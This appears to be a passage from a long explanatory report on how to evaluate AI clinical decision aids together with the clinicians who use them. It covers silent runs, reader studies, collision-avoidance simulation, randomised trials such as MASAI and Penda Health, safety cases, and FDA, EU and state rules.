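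NIST deliberately prescribes no standard list of tests because AI systems and their uses vary so much. According to Marks, a risk consultant, the draft also warns that a measure can stop being useful once people treat it as a target. That is a sound reason for flexibility, but flexibility also lets a vendor choose tests that its product will pass. Marks suggests that buyers ask what the evaluation did not test. For a sepsis aid, they should also ask how many of the test patients had sepsis. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 6 October 2026 and may still revise it.

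## Testing people and system together, from simulation to randomised trials

Tests on stored records can measure how often the sepsis aid misses a patient with sepsis, but not how often clinicians notice the mistake. For that, the hospital needs a joint evaluation, which measures the decisions of people using the aid. Evaluators usually begin with tests that can't hurt anyone and move on to real patients if the results are good enough. The early tests are cheaper and faster, but they leave out more of what happens on a ward.

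### Running the aid silently

In a silent run, the aid processes live data but nobody treating patients sees its output. South Birmingham's breast screening service in England ran software called MIA this way for eight months, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). Two people read each mammogram as usual, while MIA separately produced a recommendation on whether to recall the woman for more tests. The readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had breast cancer. The service then reviewed the cases in which MIA's recommendation differed from the readers' decision.

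A silent run can expose faults that don't show up in stored records, such as blood results that reach the aid too late. It also keeps the aid from influencing treatment and so changing the outcomes it predicts. The sepsis hospital sees about 167 patients with sepsis a month, so a one-month silent run can measure a sensitivity near 90% to within about 4.6 percentage points.

But clinicians investigate only the patients they themselves suspect, so the hospital may never learn whether some of the aid's alerts about other patients were right. It also learns nothing about how clinicians would respond to these alerts. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a predictor can be accurate even if acting on its scores does not improve outcomes.

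### Reader studies

In a reader study, clinicians judge the same cases with and without the aid, often several weeks apart so that they forget their first answers. Comparing each reader with themselves reduces the effect of differences in skill. Using many readers and many cases makes it less likely that the result depends on a few unusual ones. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study in which mammography software raised readers' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Reading took about as long with the software (149 seconds) as without it (146 seconds).

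Because researchers choose the cases, they can safely measure how often clinicians err after wrong advice, which is the quantity *a* in the team-error formula. Estimating a value near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 judgments made after wrong advice, or 20 from each of 20 clinicians, and more if the clinicians differ a lot. If the aid gave wrong advice in 10% of the test cases, each clinician would have to judge 200 cases to provide those 20. Researchers could cut this to 40 cases by making half the advice wrong, but the clinicians might notice and become warier than they would be at work.

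The nursing study used a method its researchers call Joint Activity Testing. In AI Frontiers, they acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm and takes considerable expertise. They are developing software to make it easier.

Reader studies can also underestimate how well people perform without help. Participants know that their answers will not affect a patient, and they may lack information they would normally have. In studies pooled by a review cited in *ESR Essentials*, AI alone had an area under the curve of 0.87 on standard mammograms, compared with 0.81 for the readers. But when researchers compared AI with radiologists' decisions during real screening, they performed about equally well. A hospital that relied only on reader studies might therefore expect too much from an aid.

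### Simulation and airborne collision avoidance

Simulation lets evaluators study situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Aviation has relied on it for decades to test the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS warns the pilots. If necessary, it then issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend" that the pilots carry out themselves.

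Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, tested the system on 500,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft. They generated these from a statistical model of 393,077 real encounters over the United States. Their main measure was the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with TCAS) / P(near collision without TCAS).

A near collision here means that the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

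| Situation | Risk ratio for version 7.1 |
|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both crews respond | 1.59% |
| Both aircraft have TCAS but one crew does not respond | 9.61% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.29% |

Without TCAS, about three in every 1,000 encounters ended in a near collision. At that rate, 500,000 ordinary encounters would produce about 1,500 near collisions, compared with 24 with TCAS if every pilot responded to it. To measure such a small number more precisely, the researchers simulated dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then corrected the results for this.

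Whether both crews responded affected the risk far more than the software version did. When both responded, upgrading from version 7.0 to 7.1 reduced the risk ratio from 1.61% to 1.59%. When one crew did not respond, the risk was six times as high.

For this reason, international rules leave pilots little discretion. They must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if an air traffic controller gives a conflicting instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in response to the earlier warning alone.

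*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, reports that many pilots don't comply with these systems' instructions. Radar data from 20 large US airports showed that pilots responded to 62% of initial instructions to climb or descend. In Europe, eight seconds after such an instruction, 27% of crews either had not responded or were doing the opposite. The reason pilots gave most often for not complying was that they could see the other aircraft.

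Aviation researchers allow for this with a formula much like the one for team error. If R is the probability that pilots respond, then

P(near collision) = R × P(near collision, both crews respond) + (1 − R) × P(near collision, one crew does not).

Dividing these by the probability without TCAS gives risk ratios. With the figures from Espindle and colleagues, the risk ratio is 2.4% at a 90% response rate and 4.6% at a 62% rate, the latter almost three times the figure for perfect compliance. The response rates come from different encounters, so this is only a rough guide.

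ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, has a version for large commercial aircraft called ACAS Xa. Its developers replaced fixed rules with tables of advice that a computer optimised in advance, using a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. The Dutch study cites research that found ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than the current system when pilots complied, and 47% safer when one crew did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories.

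These estimates mostly assume a standard pilot who reacts after five seconds. When the Dutch study varied pilots' reactions and sensor errors, it found that conventional methods often underestimated the risk of a near collision, and consistently more so for a development version of ACAS Xa than for TCAS. A crude model of human behaviour can therefore make a new system look better than it is. Some simulations are more cautious, such as the NASA tests Wu described of a related system, ACAS Xr. These used about 3.5 million and 7 million encounters, with simulated pilots who could take up to 19 seconds to respond.

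Large simulations can miss serious faults. Chludzinski (1999) evaluated version 7 of TCAS on about two million simulated encounters based on recorded flights. After airlines adopted it, two problems emerged. TCAS sometimes failed to reverse its advice when a situation got worse. Espindle and colleagues report this failure as a suspected factor in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. Pilots also often responded to the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by doing the opposite of what was intended, for example by climbing faster instead of more slowly. A simulation in which pilots always understand the instruction could not have revealed this second problem. Version 7.1 changed the words to "Level off, level off".

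Accurate simulation is harder for the hospital than for aviation, because physics limits how two aircraft can move in the next minute, but nobody has an equally good model of how a clinician reads a chart. In the chatbot study by Bean and colleagues, language models playing patients did better than real people. Instead of simulating its clinicians, the hospital could put them through simulated shifts, which would give far fewer cases but show how real people respond.

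### Small supervised use

In the next stage, a few clinicians use the aid with real patients under close supervision. To limit the danger, the aid might only add cases for review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that took this approach. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a preset level, the case went to a meeting for a joint decision even if neither radiologist had marked it. This arrangement proved better than conventional double reading.

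DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for studies at this early stage. Researchers who follow it describe the users and their training, how the aid fits into the users' work, how often users agreed with it, and any errors or harm. They also report changes to the aid during the study, since one purpose of supervised use is to find and fix problems.

A small study can't rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, treating 100 patients without an incident shows only that the incident rate is probably below 3%. Clinicians may also be more careful under the study's supervision than they will be later.

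### How large a randomised trial must be

A randomised trial uses chance to decide who works with the aid, so that any other differences between the groups are due to luck. The number of decisions it needs depends on the difference that researchers want to detect. If p₁ is the error rate without the aid and p₂ the rate with it, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

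decisions. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For a fall in errors from 10% to 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 decisions per group.

Researchers often have to randomise clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who has learned something from the aid can't forget it for the next patient. One clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other, so 50 decisions from one person provide less information than one decision from each of 50 people. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of all variation that comes from differences between clinicians. If each clinician makes m decisions, the trial must be larger by a factor of

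1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 decisions per clinician and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98. The trial then needs about 6,400 decisions per group, or 128 clinicians in each.

| Fall in error rate | Decisions per group, if independent | Decisions per group, with 50 per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 850 |
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| 10% to 9% | 13,500 | 26,700 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 9,200 |

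The last row is close to the sepsis hospital's problem. Missing 20 of its 2,000 sepsis patients a year is an error rate of 1%, and missing 10 is 0.5%. Only patients with sepsis count towards this comparison, so the trial would need more than four and a half years of the hospital's patients, even before adjusting for clinicians. The hospital would have to join a trial with many other hospitals or accept a less direct measure.

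### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest field evidence for an AI aid comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Because a radiologist still examined every mammogram, the trial avoided the main danger of triage, which is that the software dismisses a case no person has checked.

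*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. The reading rule would produce about the same fall in workload. If 90% of mammograms need one reading and 10% need two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction.

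Finding more cancers does not prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares rates of interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

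MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse by more than a set margin. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 18% more. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading was not much worse, with about half the work. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* went too far in announcing fewer missed cancers. It cited 82 interval cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be chance.

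Gommers and colleagues also found higher sensitivity with AI support, 80.5% against 73.8%, and the same specificity, 98.5%. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. If AI support had reduced interval cancers but found no extra cancers at screening, sensitivity would have risen only to about 76%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those might have caused serious illness years later, but finding any that would never have harmed the woman was overdiagnosis.

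MASAI measured errors and workload but not overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points out, so the effect of AI-supported screening on women's health remains uncertain. The trial also tested the reading rule and the software's marks together, so it can't show which was responsible for the gains.

Larger studies without randomisation found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without AI. In Denmark, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while reading workload fell by a third. Other differences between the groups may explain part of these gains.

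Radiologists using AI in MASAI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, even though they were not independent of the AI. Dependence between person and aid evidently does not rule out a better result. But such a trial may miss slower effects on people's skills. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of how often doctors found precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI. They found them in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have changed over the same period, so the study does not prove that the AI caused the decline.

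### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on patients' health comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check what clinicians enter in patients' records. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) first studied the tool in a quality improvement study of 39,849 patient visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Several of the study's authors worked for OpenAI, which supplied the model.

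A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the world's first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

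The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered patients who returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm, including from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI support and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

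The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics, which may explain the reversal. One clinic had 24 patients without AI support and 329 with it, while another had 585 without it and 90 with it. Any apparent benefit therefore depends on the statistical adjustment. The researchers' estimate of AI's effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

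They had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, a very large effect, and increased its size by a factor of 1.5 to allow for grouping by clinician. With about 90 visits per clinician, that factor implies an intraclass correlation of only 0.006. If the correlation had been 0.02, as in the worked example, the factor would have been 2.78 and the trial would have been too small to reliably detect even a halving of failures.

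The trial also had experts review 2,000 records for errors. They were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds 1.74 times as high) and the treatment plan (1.71 times) appropriate when the clinician had AI support. Since clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. There was no clear difference in whether patients received antibiotics correctly. As for workload, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

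Clinicians made limited use of the advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and rejected the rest. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4% of cases. This is the opposite of the problem in the nursing study, where people followed bad advice. AI Consult responded to what clinicians had already entered, which may have made its advice easier to set aside. Clinicians' reluctance to follow good advice could help explain why it did not clearly improve patients' health.

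The researchers call the tool safe in their summary, but their data support only the weaker claim that independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the AI. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harm. Detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

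The researchers followed CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting randomised trials of AI. Researchers who follow it should identify the version of the AI, describe its inputs and outputs, explain how people used it and analyse its errors. The Kenyan report specifies that the tool ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and gives its settings. Following the guideline lets a hospital see whether the result applies to the product it wants to buy, but does not make a trial well designed.

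### Whether trials are too slow

A vendor that updates its aid every month can object that the product will be obsolete by the time any trial's results are published. MASAI's final results appeared almost five years after the trial began. OpenAI had released newer models than GPT-4o before the Kenyan results appeared, and the researchers treat those results as a snapshot. If the aid works, patients it would have helped also go untreated during the delay.

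But without a trial, the hospital does not know whether the aid works. The aid might lead clinicians to miss more cases. Even a small change can do harm. Pilots misunderstood a TCAS instruction introduced in an upgrade, although engineers had tested that upgrade extensively.

Trials can also be faster than the objection assumes. The Kenyan researchers enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks, because the clinics' existing record system could switch the tool on for some clinicians and off for others. They followed each patient for two weeks. Most of the delay came afterwards, in analysis, writing and peer review. The journal accepted the paper almost a year after enrolment ended. A hospital running its own trial could act on the results much sooner.

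Trial size is a harder problem, because few vendors could recruit enough hospitals for every update. Detecting a fall in missed sepsis cases from 10% to 8% within one month would take about 39 hospitals of this size, or 77 if grouping by clinician doubled the number of patients needed.

A hospital network can reduce the conflict between speed and evidence by introducing the aid to its sites in random order. Every site eventually gets it, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Sánchez mentions a trial in four stroke centres that used this design. The network would have to allow for other changes in care during the rollout, and be willing to stop if the early sites did worse.

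Not every update needs a new randomised trial. If the vendor replaces the sepsis model but the screen, the threshold and the clinicians' task stay the same, the hospital could begin with stored cases, a silent run and a short reader study of the new version's mistakes. Another randomised trial is much easier to justify if the update changes what clinicians see or do. For example, a new display that shows "low risk" beside patients without an alert could lead clinicians to examine fewer of them, even if the new model is more accurate.

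## Safety cases and what regulators require

By this stage the hospital has results from stored records, a silent run, a joint evaluation and a few weeks of supervised use. None of them shows that the emergency department will miss no more than 10 sepsis cases a year. Someone has to explain how the results fit together and what the hospital is assuming where it has none. Engineers do this in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

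Britain made safety cases a legal duty for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that each operator argue for the safety of its own platform and that a regulator examine the argument, which puts the burden of proof on the operator. Pan and colleagues include a "reliability case" among the older methods that carry over to AI. A reliability case lists the operating envelope, the metrics, the test results and the refresh triggers, meaning the events after which the evidence no longer counts.

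### A safety case for the sepsis aid

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that, among adults in its emergency department, no more than 10 of the year's 2,000 sepsis patients will go without timely treatment. A patient can go untreated in two ways. The aid and every other check may miss her, or the aid may raise a correct alert that nobody acts on in time. Let s be the aid's sensitivity, c the share of its missed cases that other checks catch, and d the share of correct alerts that don't lead to timely treatment. Then

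untreated patients = 2,000 × [(1 − s)(1 − c) + s × d].

Each of the three quantities needs its own claim. The results in this table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid raises an alert for 90% of patients with sepsis (s) | 1,800 of 2,000 in last year's records, and 150 of 167 in a one-month silent run | The records identify nearly everyone who had sepsis | A new model version, alert threshold or blood analyser |
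| Clinicians act on correct alerts in time (d is close to zero) | 100 of 100 patients during supervised use | Clinicians respond as quickly when nobody is watching | Fewer staff, or more alerts per shift |
| Other checks catch 95% of the cases the aid misses (c) | 180 of 200 such cases in a joint evaluation | Future missed cases resemble the test cases | A new screen, or an end to the nurse's review |

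The third claim fails. Catching 180 of 200 cases is a rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. At that rate, about 20 patients a year would go untreated, though the true number could be from 12 to 28.

The second claim is the bigger worry, but nobody would notice this from the test reports alone, because the supervised period produced no failures. By the rule of three, 100 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, or 54 of the year's 1,800 correct alerts. To show that no more than two a year fail, the hospital would need about 2,700 correct alerts in a row that led to timely treatment, which would take a year and a half. Even then, the other checks would have to catch 192 of the 200 missed cases to stay within the limit.

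Overall confidence also falls as the number of claims grows. If each of the three claims had passed a test at 95% confidence, the chance of accepting at least one false claim could be as high as 15%.

The hospital might instead compare outcomes with and without the aid. That comparison has to include the nurse's review and the blood-pressure rule, which would work without the aid too. Without the aid, clinicians would miss 300 cases a year. If the other two checks caught 90% of those, 30 patients would go untreated, compared with 20 when the aid is used. The aid would then save 10 patients a year, rather than the 280 it seems to save when those checks are left out of the comparison. That may still justify buying it, but the hospital set out to prove a different claim.

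### Matching the claim to the evidence

Mukundan and colleagues propose a related document, the validity case, for AI systems whose outputs affect people's rights or opportunities. An institution would have to state what it claims to know about a person, show why the evidence supports that claim, and limit its use of the system accordingly. It would need stronger evidence when the consequences are more serious, and would have to claim less if its evidence were weak. The proposal sets no universal accuracy threshold, so an assessor would judge the evidence against the severity of possible errors, whether they can be reversed, and what alternatives exist.

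The assessor would reach one of four findings, which are easiest to follow with the sepsis aid:

- The claim has no defensible meaning. If the screen labels patients "low risk" and nobody has defined the risk or the period it covers, the hospital must reword the label or remove it.
- The claim makes sense but lacks evidence. The aid might work for children, but until the hospital has tested it on them, it should not use it on them.
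- The evidence supports a limited use. The hospital may let alerts add patients for urgent review, and nothing more.
- The evidence contradicts the claim. Since the other checks caught only 90% of missed cases, the hospital must stop relying on them to catch 95%, and look again at patients who may have suffered as a result.

They also reject averaging everything into one score, because excellent evidence on one question could then hide a serious gap in another. In the sepsis case, a large and careful study of the aid's sensitivity does not make up for the second claim resting on only 100 patients.

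The vendor supplies evidence of what the aid can do and where it fails, and the hospital has to justify using it on its own patients, with its own staff and procedures. Any limit on the aid's use must also appear on the screen and in staff instructions, because a restriction that appears only in a technical file is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour.

Courts and benefits offices may need the validity case more than hospitals do, because they often use their systems to interpret a person's conduct. In an example from Mukundan and colleagues, an employer's model predicts which applicants will stay for a year, and managers read a low score as a lack of diligence. Even if the prediction is accurate, it doesn't measure diligence or show that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. A benefits office could make the same mistake by treating a model that accurately predicts which claims contain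 discrepancies as a fraud detector, since many discrepancies are honest errors.

In medicine, the data sometimes support a developer's claim more directly. Diabetic retinopathy causes damage that is visible in photographs of the retina, so a model that detects it in those photographs measures roughly what its developers say it measures. This is harder to achieve for sepsis. If developers label every patient who received antibiotics as a case, they train the model to predict which patients clinicians suspected of having sepsis, which is not quite the same as predicting which patients had it.

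The validity case is still a proposal. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a completed template proves nothing by itself, and that someone must still test whether different assessors reach consistent findings and whether decisions improve.

### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

The best-known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence in its favour. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. He thought a competent safety case would have identified the danger that caused the fire.

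Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will find reasons to believe it. She wanted analysts to look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis. Supporters of safety cases have accepted much of this criticism. Some now require authors to record each serious objection, called a defeater, and either answer it with evidence or mark it as unresolved.

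For the sepsis aid, one defeater would be that the recorded sepsis cases leave out patients whose sepsis nobody diagnosed. Suppose there were 50 such patients last year and the aid raised no alert for any of them. Its sensitivity would be 87.8% instead of 90%, and it would have missed 250 patients instead of 200. A reviewer who read 500 random records from the roughly 88,200 patients with neither an alert nor a diagnosis would have about a 75% chance of finding none of the 50. Someone who wanted to refute the claim would first check the records of patients who returned to hospital or died within a few days.

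Another remedy, which Mukundan and colleagues recommend wherever feasible, is to set the standard before anyone sees the results. If the hospital had not written down 95% in advance, it could easily have described 180 out of 200 as a strong result. They also want an independent assessor when consequences are severe, assumptions are contested or the institution has an incentive to approve. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that it too had failed to do its job, so independence is not enough. The assessor also needs access to the raw results, time to look for counterexamples and the power to say no.

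### What the rules require now

Few rules on AI-assisted decisions require anything as complete as a safety case. The table separates three kinds of proof a regulator could ask for: that the aid is accurate, that people make good decisions with it, and that the people affected end up better off.

| Rule | Status | Proof about the aid | Proof about the team | Proof about outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
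| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), exempt decision-support software | Statute of 2016, with non-binding guidance of January 2026 | No FDA review, but the vendor should describe its validation to users | No | No |
| FDA, AI medical devices | In force | Yes | For some devices, such as certain imaging aids | Rarely |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | People must be able to oversee the system, but no required result | No |
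| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Guidance and proposals | Yes | Yes, through human-factors evidence | Indirectly, through aircraft safety assessment |
| US federal rules on high-impact AI | Binding on federal agencies since 2025 | Yes | Training and oversight, but no required result | Expected benefits and monitoring, but no trial |
| State laws of 2026 on health insurance and clinical judgement | Enacted | No | A person must decide or keep independent judgement | No |

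### The FDA and the clinician who can check

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. Congress excluded it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) summarises the four conditions for exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must use ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and individual test results. It must support a professional's judgement and not issue commands, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

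The sepsis aid could meet the first two conditions if it uses single readings of temperature and pulse, since the FDA does not generally treat those as a pattern. A version that took a continuous feed from a bedside monitor would not meet them.

The third condition has become easier to meet. Software that gives only one recommendation used to risk failing it, but the FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program might suggest a specific antibiotic based on a patient's history. The National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

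Time pressure is the main obstacle to the sepsis aid being exempt from device regulation. Under its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), urgency now counts under the fourth condition, because the FDA believes clinicians are more prone to automation bias when they have too little time to consider other information. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) describes the agency as having removed its discussion of urgency and automation bias, but that is true only of the third condition. A sepsis alert is urgent almost by definition, so its vendor should expect to need FDA review.

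The experimental evidence does not support the assumption behind the fourth condition, that clinicians who can understand the basis for a recommendation will catch its mistakes. The FDA asks whether a clinician is able to understand that basis, and it applies this test whether or not the software uses AI, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026). In the Ohio State study, nurses had the vital signs in front of them and could have reviewed the basis for misleading predictions, but they followed the predictions anyway. A vendor can satisfy the condition without measuring how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

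If the aid is a device, the vendor must usually show the FDA how well it performs. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This rarely requires a randomised trial. For some imaging aids, the FDA has asked for reader studies, which test people and software together. In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators listed the performance of the "human-AI team" among ten non-binding principles of good machine-learning practice.

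In 2026 the agency has generally moved towards fewer requirements before sale. The day after it issued the new guidance, it withdrew a 2017 document on how to evaluate medical software clinically. Commissioner Makary also said he planned a risk-based framework for AI that would move in a "deregulatory direction" and emphasise monitoring after sale.

Generative AI may get its own rules. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use it and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper grades risk by how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that structure and recommends that it help determine how much evidence the FDA expects, which is close to the principle behind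 the validity case. The Chamber, which represents device makers and AI developers, among others, also warns against rules that would delay products. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The two axes don't account for how often clinicians accept a device's advice. A device that only advises scores low on independence, so it might face lighter requirements. But if clinicians accept nearly everything it recommends, it is almost independent in practice. To detect this, the FDA would have to ask what share of the device's wrong advice clinicians reject.

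### European rules on oversight and accuracy

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in medicine, courts and public benefits. Providers must manage risks, test the system, check that their data suit the intended setting and examine what those data are assumed to measure. They must also make the system appropriately accurate and state its accuracy in the instructions. The oversight article requires them to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The article also specifically mentions helping overseers stay aware of automation bias.

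The Act sets no minimum for how many errors those overseers must catch. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and still not know whether clinicians reject half of the system's wrong advice or a tenth. The Act requires more than putting a person in the loop, but it does not solve the problem that critics of mandated oversight have identified.

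These duties have not yet taken effect. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, partly because the means of compliance were not ready. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026), based partly on 20 consultations, found that the technical standards were incomplete and that notified bodies, the organisations that check products before sale, had too little capacity. In the meantime, European hospitals have some protection because the EU's medical device rules already require manufacturers to evaluate a product's clinical benefit.

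Aviation regulators ask for more detail about the person using the system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates systems that assist a human from those that work with one as a team, and adds requirements as the system takes on more of the work. Applicants have to define the operational domain, show that the training data and process produce the intended behaviour, and provide evidence that the crew can understand and use the output. In late 2025 the agency proposed more formal specifications based on this work. Aviation already treated crew workload as a safety effect, so asking for evidence about the team is a natural extension.

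### US federal agencies and the states

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers the expected benefit and an independent review. The agency must also train the staff who use the system, keep monitoring it, and offer affected people a way to appeal. Agency officials can grant waivers. A sepsis aid in a veterans' hospital would very likely qualify as high-impact. The memorandum doesn't bind state agencies, so it would not have covered Michigan's unemployment system.

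State legislatures have concentrated on who makes the decision. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counted 115 AI measures passed by 30 state legislatures in 2026. Eight states limited health insurers' use of AI as the sole basis for denying or reducing coverage. At least five restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed person to provide therapy. California required health facilities to make sure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools.

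The insurance laws address a real danger, since an automated denial can leave a patient without treatment and without anyone to argue with. But an insurer can comply with a ban on relying "solely" on AI by having an employee spend ten seconds on each denial before signing it, which may hardly change the number of wrong denials. A state could ask insurers to report how often reviewers overrule the system and how often patients win on appeal. A high success rate on appeal would suggest that the reviewers are missing errors.

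California's requirement poses a different difficulty. Making sure that no manager punishes a clinician for overriding the aid is possible and worth doing, but it doesn't make her judgement statistically independent once she has seen the score. The only way for a hospital to get that independence is to record her opinion before she sees it.

### What expert bodies recommend

The European Academies' Science Advisory Council (EASAC) takes the most demanding position, in a report by 22 scientists that it published in September 2026 together with the Federation of European Academies of Medicine (FEAM). According to EASAC's *"AI in European Healthcare" Report Launched*, the two bodies want health systems to treat AI like any other medical measure, with proven benefits, understood risks and continuous monitoring. They call for mandatory evaluation of net benefit before and after deployment, covering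 clinical outcomes, safety, equity, quality of life and cost-effectiveness.

This would test the team as well as the aid, because a patient's outcome depends on what the clinician does with the advice. It also matches the experimental evidence better than any of the rules in the table. The report covers randomised trials and pragmatic trials, which are run under everyday conditions (InterAcademy Partnership, 2026). It warns that a system can do well in tests and fail with real patients because of differences in population, equipment or working practices (*Las academias europeas reclaman más control sobre la IA en sanidad*, ABC Color, 2026). It also describes letting AI alone decide the order in which emergency patients receive care as premature.

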